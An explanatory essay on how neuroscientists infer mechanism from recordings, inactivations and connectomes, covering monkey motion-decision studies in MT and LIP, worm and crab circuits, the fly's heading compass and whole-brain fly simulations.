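The monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while dots flicker on a screen. Some of the dots move together, to the left or to the right, and the others jump at random. To people, the display looks like a weak flow of motion over a background of twinkling dots (Shadlen and Newsome, 1996). The monkey answers with a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes, to one of two targets, and gets a drink if it is right. The share of dots that move together is the *coherence*. At 50% the direction is obvious, and at 3% the monkey makes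 many mistakes. At 0% there is no right answer, so the computer picks one at random to reward.

Most of the experiments concern two areas of the cortex. Each neuron in the middle temporal area (MT) responds to motion in one small region of the visual field and fires most for one direction. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire when the monkey plans a saccade to a particular place, and many keep firing while the monkey waits to make it. Experimenters recording from MT therefore put the dots where the neuron responds, while those recording from LIP usually put one of the targets there.

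### An account of how the monkey decides

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) found that chemical lesions of MT impair the judgement, that MT neurons are sensitive enough to account for the monkey's accuracy, and that electrical stimulation of MT can change the monkey's answer. The stimulation result came from *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) passed a weak current into MT while the monkey watched the dots. Neighbouring MT neurons tend to respond most strongly to similar directions, so the current could excite a group tuned to rightward motion, for example, and the monkey then chose "right" more often. Researchers can express the size of this effect as the change in coherence that would have shifted the choices by the same amount.

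In 2002, Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen recorded from LIP while monkeys answered as soon as they were ready, so the response time showed how long each decision took. Before a monkey chose the target in a neuron's part of the visual field, the neuron's firing rate climbed, faster when the motion was stronger. Just before the saccade, the rate reached about the same level however strong the motion was.

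A neuron that kept a running total of the evidence would behave like this. In a simple version of the idea, the total at time t is

V(t) = Σₛ [ R(s) − L(s) ]

Here R(s) and L(s) are the activity, at moment s, of MT neurons that prefer rightward and leftward motion, and the sum runs from the start of the motion to time t. The monkey chooses "right" when V reaches a threshold B and "left" when it reaches −B. Strong motion drives V quickly to the correct threshold. With weak motion, noise in the neurons' firing makes V wander, so V takes longer to reach a threshold and sometimes reaches the wrong one. The model therefore explains why monkeys are slower and less accurate when coherence is low.

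In Marr's terms this is an algorithm, and the recordings suggested how the brain implements it. MT would supply the evidence, LIP would add it up, and a saccade would follow once LIP's activity was high enough. But a neuron that received a copy of the total from elsewhere would show the same ramp.

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) tried to settle this by stimulating LIP during the task. The current made the monkeys slightly more likely to choose the target in the stimulated neurons' part of the visual field, and changed their response times about as much as a small change in V would. But the current may also have spread along nerve fibres to a connected area and shifted the choices from there.

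### Silencing MT and LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and LIP and silenced both areas in the same two monkeys. Their display had 19 small striped patches instead of dots. The stripes drifted in seven pulses over about a second, and the monkey reported the overall direction. The firing of MT neurons varied with the strength and direction of the motion, and the firing of LIP neurons ramped up or down as in the earlier studies.

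The researchers then measured how closely each neuron's activity went with the monkey's choice when the display was exactly the same. They used *choice probability*,

CP = P(r₁ > r₂) + ½ P(r₁ = r₂)

where r₁ is the neuron's spike count on a random trial that ended in the choice it favours, and r₂ its count on a random trial that ended in the other choice. This is the same quantity as the AUROC used to score circuit-finding methods, so 0.5 means no relation. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Anyone who went by correlation alone would have picked LIP as the area that matters more for the decision.

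To silence an area, Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits the cell bodies of neurons but spares fibres that merely pass through, which closes one of the bypass routes that Woodward's account of intervention rules out. Electrodes a millimetre or more away confirmed in every session that the neurons had fallen silent. The researchers then fitted a curve to the monkey's choices:

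P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

P(x) is the proportion of trials on which the monkey chooses one target when the motion towards it has strength x. The slope β measures the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and α measures its bias towards one side.

With MT silenced, sensitivity fell by 68.5% on average over six sessions. It returned to normal when the researchers moved the display to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, so the monkeys were not simply drowsy. With LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the bias hardly changed.

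Katz and colleagues used a second task to check whether the drug was having enough effect. Two targets flashed up briefly, and the monkey could look at the remembered position of either one for a reward. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by about 9% and made saccades to that side less accurate. The injections therefore affected behaviour, but they had no measurable effect on the motion judgement. The researchers also ran six sessions with both targets on the affected side, to make it harder for LIP in the other hemisphere to compensate, and again found no clear change.

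They suggest that LIP's decision signals may arrive as feedback from other areas or result from the monkeys' long training. They also leave open the possibility that LIP normally contributes, along with other areas that can do the task without it. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) found a similar result in rats that judge streams of sounds. A frontal and a parietal area both track the accumulating evidence, but only silencing the frontal area substantially impaired the rats' judgements.

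### Replies on behalf of LIP

Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported in 2019 that silencing LIP does impair decisions. Their monkeys learned to look at a green spot if dots moved up and to the left, and at a red spot if they moved the opposite way. The monkeys did worse while the drug was active and recovered when it wore off, and the activity of the same group of neurons was then strongly correlated with these decisions. The University of Chicago's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness is crucial to decision making* explains the conflict by saying that the 2016 study tested only LIP's role in planning where to look, whereas LIP does more to interpret what the animal sees. Katz and colleagues had already written that nobody had yet tried silencing LIP neurons that covered the moving display. In their own LIP sessions, the silenced neurons covered a target instead.

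This can't be the whole explanation, because Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, kept the dots on the unaffected side and still found an effect. They mapped how far the relevant neurons extended in each monkey, then silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as the 2016 study had. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of a pair of targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus made LIP neurons produce an artificial receptor, which silenced them when the monkey received a particular drug.

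In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they got about 60% of the trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% when the other one was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions, which were held days apart.

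Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that unaffected areas took over, within a session and again more gradually across sessions, and that an area can therefore contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. Brain imaging fits this idea. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes monkeys with LIP silenced in one hemisphere. When these monkeys still chose a target on the affected side, several areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual. Nobody yet knows how the unaffected areas take over.

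Compensation could explain much of the 2016 result, because averaging over whole sessions would shrink a bias confined to the early trials of early sessions. But Katz and colleagues had looked for changes within and between sessions and found none, so the smaller volume they silenced may matter more. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the drifting patches were so conspicuous that the monkeys didn't need to add up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues had also tried ordinary moving dots and again saw no disruption, though in only two experiments.

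The new result also supports the original account less strongly than it may seem to. If LIP added up the evidence, one might expect its loss to make monkeys less sensitive to motion, but the effects on sensitivity differed from animal to animal. The consistent effect was a bias, which could also appear if one target had become less valuable. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that one should expect a bias, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both choices.

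### When silencing exaggerates an area's role

Compensation makes an area look less important than it is, but sudden silencing can make an area look more important, as Bence Ölveczky's laboratory discovered by accident. The laboratory had trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Silencing the motor cortex with muscimol ruined the performance. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy that region permanently to see whether the result would be the same.

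Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, report that a rat whose skill had collapsed under muscimol performed normally ten days after a permanent lesion, with no practice in between. The lesions were far larger than the region the drug reached. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, so two standard interventions made the area look necessary, although the rats could perform the skill without it.

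The researchers worked out a likely reason in zebra finches. A finch's song depends on an area called HVC, which receives excitatory signals from a smaller area called Nif. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, adult birds sang something like the formless babble of young birds. When they destroyed Nif, the birds resumed singing two days later, with their song almost unchanged.

To see what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side in birds that already had electrodes in HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The first songs after the lesion were often badly degraded, but by the second day the songs were back to normal and the pattern of activity in HVC had largely recovered. The researchers also built a computer model of HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, each group triggering the next. Without input from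 Nif, many of the model's neurons did not reach their firing threshold and the song broke off early. When each neuron gradually adjusted its threshold to restore its usual firing rate, the songs ran to the end again.

On this evidence Nif is *permissive* for the song, meaning that HVC needs input from Nif to work normally at that moment but does not get the song's pattern from it. An *instructive* area would supply information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Recovery after a lesion does not by itself show which role an area had. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that either the area was never directly involved or another area has learned to replace it. The rats and finches recovered without practice, so they had no chance to relearn the skill, which supports the first explanation in their case.

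The same doubt applies to LIP. The early bias in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys might have arisen because inactivating LIP suddenly disrupted the areas that receive its output, and might have disappeared as those areas readjusted. Two of their observations make this less likely. At the end of a session, two monkeys still neglected treats on the affected side, so the recovery was specific to the task they had been practising. The improvement also carried over from one muscimol session to the next, although the drug had worn off in between, which looks more like learning than like neurons resetting their thresholds.

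Silencing too much or too little tissue can also mislead. *What can we learn from inactivation studies*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, notes that a drug that spreads into neighbouring areas makes its target seem more important than it is, while a part of the target that stays active may be enough to sustain some of the behaviour.

### Decision signals across the whole brain

LIP became famous partly because researchers recorded there. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trains mice on one standard task, instead recorded across almost the whole brain. In the task, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, with 699 probes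 passing through 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 sources of spikes. Some of these combined signals from several cells, and 75,708 were clearly single neurons.

Simple statistical probes could read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas with enough neurons to analyse. They could tell from nearly every area whether the mouse had just received a reward, though this may largely reflect licking. Mice turn the wheel in such similar ways that activity in one mouse's brain can partly "predict" the wheel movements of another mouse in another session, so the researchers had to correct for this.

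The side of the pattern also usually predicts the mouse's choice, so a probe for one may be reading the other. Meshulam and colleagues therefore compared trials that differed in only one of the two. By this stricter test, 0.5% of neurons tracked the side of the pattern, and 4% tracked the coming choice in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, while signals in many areas of the cortex were relatively weak.

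Meshulam and colleagues say that their data cannot show what each area contributes, but also that the data rule out a model in which only a few systems support the behaviour. The second claim is too strong. If LIP can carry a strong decision signal that monkeys can do without, most of the areas on the map might also carry signals that the behaviour does not depend on, and only interventions could establish whether they do.

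Larger recordings alone will not remove this difficulty. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded from 3,072 channels at once in mice that made complex sequences of licks, and traced where and when decision signals emerged in more than 20 regions. An area whose signal appears after the movement cannot have caused it, but an earlier signal may still be a by-product. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) adds an intervention, measuring choice probability in visual areas MT and V4 before and after silencing the local neurons. The measurements use local field potentials, which can also reflect signals arriving from elsewhere, and so help to separate the part of the choice signal that influences the decision from the part that does not.

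### What follows from a signal, a deficit or a shifted choice

A brain area can carry a decision signal without the animal needing that area. Both sides of the dispute over LIP can accept this, because Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys eventually performed almost without bias while part of LIP was still silenced. Features in language models can likewise be active without affecting the output. An animal can also need an area that doesn't carry the relevant information. A finch cannot sing properly just after losing Nif, even though the pattern of its song is stored elsewhere.

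If stimulating an area shifts the choice, there is some causal route from that area to the choice. The decision may not normally use that route, and the animal may not need the area either, as the rats' motor cortex illustrates.

The absence of a deficit is also hard to interpret. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger saccades. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, reports that monkeys recover if they permanently lose either area, but have lasting trouble if they lose both. Someone who removed one area at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, just as researchers using single lesions drew wrong conclusions about the network that played Space Invaders. The absence of a deficit does show that the remaining parts are sufficient for that task, at least after they have had time to adjust.

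MT passes all these tests. It carries the motion signal, monkeys judge motion badly without it, and applying a current there shifts their choices in a predictable direction. But these results don't show how the brain adds up MT's signals or when it stops adding. Someone who knew how the brain makes the choice, though, could work out which areas the monkey needs and what a given current would do.

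Some experiments now test separate parts of the model. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing the superior colliculus during the dot task made monkeys take longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak, as raising the threshold B would. Silencing LIP has produced either a bias or no effect, with no sign of a changed threshold. This suggests that different areas set different terms of the model, and that experimenters can change one without the other, as Woodward requires of the parts of a mechanism. The largest gap is that it is still unclear which neurons compute the sum, V, or whether any single area is essential for computing it.

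## Nervous systems with known wiring: the worm, the crab's stomach and the fly's compass

Nobody has a wiring diagram of the monkey brain that could show which neurons add up the evidence about moving dots. For a few smaller animals, researchers have a *connectome*, a complete wiring diagram of all or part of a nervous system. They make it by cutting the tissue into very thin slices, photographing each slice with an electron microscope and tracing every neuron from slice to slice.

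Neuroscientists have long disagreed about the value of these maps. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a public debate in 2012, in which Sebastian Seung argued that a connectome could reveal the brain's computations. Anthony Movshon replied that someone who knew every connection would still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. The video-game chip seems to support Movshon, since its wiring diagram was not enough to explain it. A connectome contains even less information than that diagram, because it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit.

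### The worm: wiring compared with measured signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that the map lacked many connections in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and that earlier attempts to fill them in had assumed, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. It says that a wiring diagram may not be sufficient for understanding a nervous system but is probably necessary.

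*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measures how signals spread between neurons, to test how well the wiring predicts the worm's activity. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably when the researchers activated the first. They call such a pair functionally connected, even if the signal passed through other neurons.

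Many pairs with a direct synapse were not functionally connected. Signals can also take indirect routes, so the researchers also simulated the network from the connectome, using gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. They then stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Over all pairs, however, the R² was below zero, where 1 would be a perfect fit, so the predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

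The signs and strengths of the connections explain part of the failure. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY with another. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted the signs and strengths in the simulation to best fit their measurements, without adding new connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

Neurons can also signal outside the wiring, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. These worms had a smaller share of functional connections, and their activity matched the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have almost no effect on three types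 of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants.

Randi and colleagues then found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Their signals were about as fast as the others, so they are not merely a slow background influence on the network.

The comparison is imperfect because the simulation makes timing assumptions that may be wrong, and the engineered worms crawl at less than a fifth of normal speed. But the case of RID depends very little on the simulation, because RID's wired routes to those neurons are indirect and rely on single-contact synapses, each found in only one of four mapped worms.

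The atlas of measured signals predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did. Its entries are causal because they come from interventions, but they list effects without the steps that produce them. The researchers activated only one neuron at a time, and say that finding out how the effects combine will require stimulating several neurons together.

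Researchers have tested later models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that controls crawling, stimulates each one and compares the results with the atlas measurements. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons for forward movement settle at higher activity than those for reversing, so the model has a built-in bias towards crawling forwards.

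### The crab's stomach: many settings, one rhythm

Even when a circuit is small and its connections are well known, how it works can remain unclear. The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of its neurons produce the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three groups fire in turn, with the cycle repeating about every second and a half in lobsters.

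The rhythm starts with a pacemaker group, which fires in bursts without outside input. It inhibits two groups of followers, LP and PY. When the pacemaker pauses, the followers rebound from the inhibition and fire, first LP, then PY. LP also inhibits the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibit each other. All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the strengths of these connections and the properties of the neurons have to be set. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved plausibly when isolated. Each synapse could have one of five strengths, or one of six if it led to PY, ranging from absent to overwhelming. The number of combinations is

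5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

and the researchers simulated all of them.

In 4,047,375 of the networks, or 20%, the three neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on 15 measurements of the rhythm in recordings of 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. To pass, a network had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobster average on every measurement. Of all the networks, 452,516, or 2.2%, passed, and they included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Some pairs of these networks had nearly identical rhythms even though every conductance the researchers compared differed by a factor of three or more.

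Conversely, networks with identical synapses produced very different rhythms if their neurons had different internal properties. A connectome would not reveal those properties, so even a perfect map of the synapses would not have shown which of these networks worked. In the later paper *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, 100 models with different settings but similar rhythms coped better with changes to their synapses than with changes inside their neurons.

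Biologists call it *degeneracy* when different arrangements produce the same result. Degeneracy makes "the mechanism" of the pyloric rhythm ambiguous. For six of the seven synapses, the successful networks covered the whole range of strengths, including zero. Lesioning the same synapse could therefore stop the rhythm in one animal and barely affect it in another, and both results would be correct. Prinz and colleagues also point out that experimenters often average over animals, which treats the differences between them as noise. If each animal has its own balanced set of values, those differences are part of how the circuit works.

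Craver's view of relevant detail offers a solution, which is that the circuit has one mechanism at a coarse level and many at a fine level. In most of the successful networks, the groups fire one after another for much the same reason, which involves a pacemaker, inhibition and rebound. The length of the cycle depends mostly on the pacemaker, since fast, medium and slow networks used different pacemaker models. But predicting what a particular lesion will do to a particular lobster requires that lobster's values.

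Only some settings work, despite the degeneracy. Almost 98% of the networks failed the strict test, and 99.9% of those that passed had a weak or absent synapse from LP to PY, which is also weak in real animals. Prinz and colleagues call their models semi-realistic and note that real circuits have to keep working under many chemical modulators, which might rule out more of the combinations.

### The fly's compass

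The fruit fly's sense of direction better illustrates the value of knowing the wiring. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the fly's brain, while the fly walked on a ball. At any moment, the neurons in one part of the ring were active. This "bump" of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned, and it followed the fly's heading even in the dark, though with some drift.

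The bump tracks heading, but the ring might merely display a heading computed by another circuit, just as LIP might receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017) by imposing a false heading on the ring. They made the neurons sensitive to light and shone a laser on one part of the ring in tethered, flying flies. A new bump formed there, and the original faded. After the laser went off, the new bump kept a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. If the ring had only been copying another circuit, the original bump should have come back.

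Kim and colleagues then lit two places at once, keeping the laser at a fixed power in one and increasing it in the other. Above some threshold, the stronger bump always suppressed the weaker one. This competition makes sense for a compass, since a fly can face only one way at a time.

These are properties of a *ring attractor*, a type of network theorists had proposed decades earlier to represent heading. Neurons that represent similar directions excite each other, and all of them inhibit the rest of the ring, so the activity settles into a single bump that can rest anywhere. A simpler network in which the most active group wins would also allow only one bump, but it would sometimes vanish and reappear far away. The flies' bump slid gradually to neighbouring positions. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman considers this the clearest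 example of a ring attractor in any nervous system.

Kim and colleagues changed the bump without significantly changing how the fly flew. Their experiment therefore shows control of an internal variable, but not steering of behaviour. In tethered flight, the bump seldom followed the fly's turns in the dark, perhaps because a tethered fly lacks the normal feedback from its balance organs. The explanation of how turning moves the bump comes from studies of walking flies.

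### One turn through the circuit

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues studied two types of neuron in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017). E-PG neurons carry the bump. Each one runs from one of 16 wedges of the ring-shaped ellipsoid body to the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure, so a copy of the bump appears in each half of the bridge. P-EN neurons run from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body, but they end slightly to one side of where the signal started. Those from the left half of the bridge are shifted clockwise, and those from the right half anticlockwise.

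Suppose the bump is at the top of the ring and the fly turns left. The turn makes the P-EN neurons in the left half of the bridge more active and those in the right half less active. Only the P-EN neurons that also receive input from the bump send much output. Those on the left excite E-PG neurons just clockwise of the top, while inhibition silences the trailing edge of the old bump. The bump therefore moves clockwise, against the direction of the turn, as a compass needle does when seen by someone who is turning. It keeps moving until the turn ends. The P-EN neurons on the two sides then drive the ring equally, and the bump stays where it is.

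A toy version with invented numbers makes this easier to check. Number the wedges clockwise and let Eₖ be the activity in wedge k. At each step,

Eₖ(next) = N[ Eₖ + p Eₖ₋₁ + q Eₖ₊₁ − ¼ Σⱼ Eⱼ ]

where N turns negative values into zero, p is the clockwise push from the left P-EN neurons, q is the anticlockwise push from the right ones, and the last term is inhibition in proportion to all the activity in the ring. When the fly is not turning, p = q = ½. During a sharp left turn, p = 1 and q = 0.

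| Moment | Wedge 3 | Wedge 4 | Wedge 5 | Wedge 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First step of the turn | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second step of the turn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One step after the turn | 0 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

The centre of the bump moves from wedge 4 to wedge 5 and stays there. With no turn, the pattern 1, 2, 1 would have persisted indefinitely, so the ring keeps a heading without any input. A turn half as sharp (p = ¾, q = ¼) moves the centre half as far in the first step, so the ring adds up turning speed over time to get direction. The toy model also reproduces Kim's laser experiment. If a bump of 2, 4, 2 appears on the far side of the ring, total activity triples, inhibition removes the old bump in a single step, and the new one shrinks to nearly the old size and persists.

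Turner-Evans and colleagues tested the assumptions behind their account separately. In ten flies walking in the dark, the difference in activity between the left and right P-EN neurons correlated with turning speed (r = 0.65 on average). As one side became more active, the other became less active, and the total stayed roughly constant, as p + q does in the toy. They also tested whether the P-EN neurons can activate the E-PG neurons, and whether the P-EN bump runs ahead of the E-PG bump during turns. They report support for most of their assumptions. Blocking the P-EN neurons' output altered the activity of the E-PG neurons.

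This comes closest so far to Petrucco's third standard. Someone who knows the circuit can work out from a starting position and a turn where the bump will end up and which connections take it there. They can also predict results they haven't seen, for example that a fly without its left P-EN neurons should have trouble updating its compass during left turns. The account does not cover how the fly uses the compass to decide where to go.

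### What wiring data added to the compass

Turner-Evans and colleagues inferred the direction of many connections from the neurons' shapes, since spiny branches usually receive signals and swollen endings usually send them. Later work on the wiring supports the overall design. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* (2024) reports that the fly's circuit has both the connections and the activity of a ring attractor. Mammals also have heading neurons, but researchers have not yet been able to measure the connections between them.

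*A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* describes a fuller version of the circuit, with four types of neuron instead of two. P-EG neurons return the signal from the bridge to the ring without a shift, which helps sustain the bump. Delta7 neurons carry inhibition between the E-PG neurons. They supply the long-range inhibition that Kim and colleagues' account needed, which Kim and colleagues could only infer by comparing models with the movements of the bump.

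Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the heading circuits of the fly and the locust, which have different patterns of inhibition and some different connections. Both models worked as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's tolerated more noise. Calling the circuits ring attractors therefore correctly explains how both insects keep their bearings, but it leaves out the differences that explain why the fly's circuit is faster.

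Even a perfect map of these connections would show them at only one moment. Randi and colleagues cite the fly's compass as a circuit whose connections change with experience, and the crab's stomach circuit as one whose connections are changed by chemical modulators. To find the ring attractor, researchers also needed a theory that predated the map. They knew which connections to look for because they knew what a compass has to do.

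### Simulating a whole fly brain

For most of the fly's brain there is no such theory, so some researchers simply run the wiring and see what it does. FlyWire, a collaboration that mapped the brain of an adult female fly, lists 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. Each neuron i follows the same two equations:

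dvᵢ/dt = [ gᵢ − (vᵢ − v₀) ] / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, v₀ its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and gᵢ the input it is receiving. Without input, the voltage returns to rest over a time set by T, and each input fades over a time set by τ. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron it connects to then receives an input of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, positive or negative depending on the chemical that the firing neuron is predicted to release. Shiu and colleagues took all the other values from earlier work, so 0.275 was the only number they could adjust.

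Flies extend their proboscis, a tubular mouthpart, when they taste sugar. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. In 100 simulations with randomly shuffled connection strengths, activity reached MN9 only once, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. The simulation correctly predicted that all ten respond, and that eight of them can activate MN9.

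The researchers also made predictions for 106 types of neuron and checked them by activating the same neurons with light in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 triggered it. The predictions were therefore 95% correct. This may be the source of the claim that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost from a company where Philip Shiu now works. Predicting "no movement" for every type would have been correct for 87% of them, so it is more informative that the simulation identified 10 of the 14 types that do trigger the movement. Over all 164 tested predictions, 91% were correct, or 84% without this screen.

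Some of the correct predictions were new. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to concentrated sugar. Experiments confirmed both.

Another prediction concerned two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. In the simulation only JO-CE activated this neuron strongly, although one would expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference. The researchers traced it to three inhibitory neurons that JO-F also activates. When they silenced these three in the simulation, JO-F could activate the grooming neuron. The simulation thus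 gave a correct prediction and also led to a mechanistic hypothesis, which nobody had yet tested by silencing the three neurons in a real fly.

The simulation fails for a neuron called Phantom, which triggers feeding in living flies but not in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally holds feeding back. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The simulation also fails for Usnea, a neuron that probably depends on the same kind of drifting chemical that Randi and colleagues found to be important in the worm. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever such signals or constant background inhibition matter. The model also omits electrical connections, through which current passes directly from one neuron to another. Eve Marder, one of the researchers behind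 the 20 million stomach circuits, told The Transmitter that a model without these connections will be missing many parallel pathways.

### Filling the gaps by training

Another approach is to use training to find the values that the connectome leaves out. Jakob Macke told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from A to B but not which route it takes. He and his colleagues assumed that the correct values must at least let the fly see. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), they fixed the connections of a simulated visual system to match the connectome and trained the unknown values until the network could detect moving objects in videos.

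The team trained 50 of these models. According to The Transmitter, the models' activity agreed almost entirely with the recordings in 26 studies of living flies, although the researchers had not fitted the models to those recordings. For example, the T4 and T5 neurons in the models detected motion, as they do in living flies. Lappalainen and colleagues found that this method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a few others, as in real brains. With fewer connections, there are fewer ways for a network to do the task with neurons that behave differently from the real ones.

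In the crab's stomach circuit, many combinations of values produce the same behaviour. If that is also true of the fly's circuit, training can still find a combination that the fly does not use. The models also suggest that some neurons outside T4 and T5 detect motion, and Macke says that only experiments can settle whether they do.

Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from many types of neuron in the fly's visual system and found that predictions from the connectome were often wrong in detail. Many models assume that a large neuron responds to a large part of the visual field, but this did not hold in the flies. Cell types with similar connections did not always respond similarly. Clandinin compares these simulations to a pointillist painting, where the overall picture is clear but a single dot means little. Training a model on behaviour can make these errors of detail worse, because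 it rewards the right output however the network produces it.

### Virtual flies with bodies

The first brain map omitted the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the legs. In September 2026, Janelia Research Campus, Google and others released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the cord. The map has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Researchers can now try to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

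Mason McGill of Janelia presented such a model at the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry signals back to the brain. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forwards made it turn. The model therefore reproduces a tracking result and a steering result.

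Realistic walking alone would have been much weaker evidence, as Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, which sent signals back to the worm's network. They then trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual animal walked very realistically even though worms have no legs, because the training had made up for whatever was wrong with the wiring. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the exercise "teaches us nothing about either animal".

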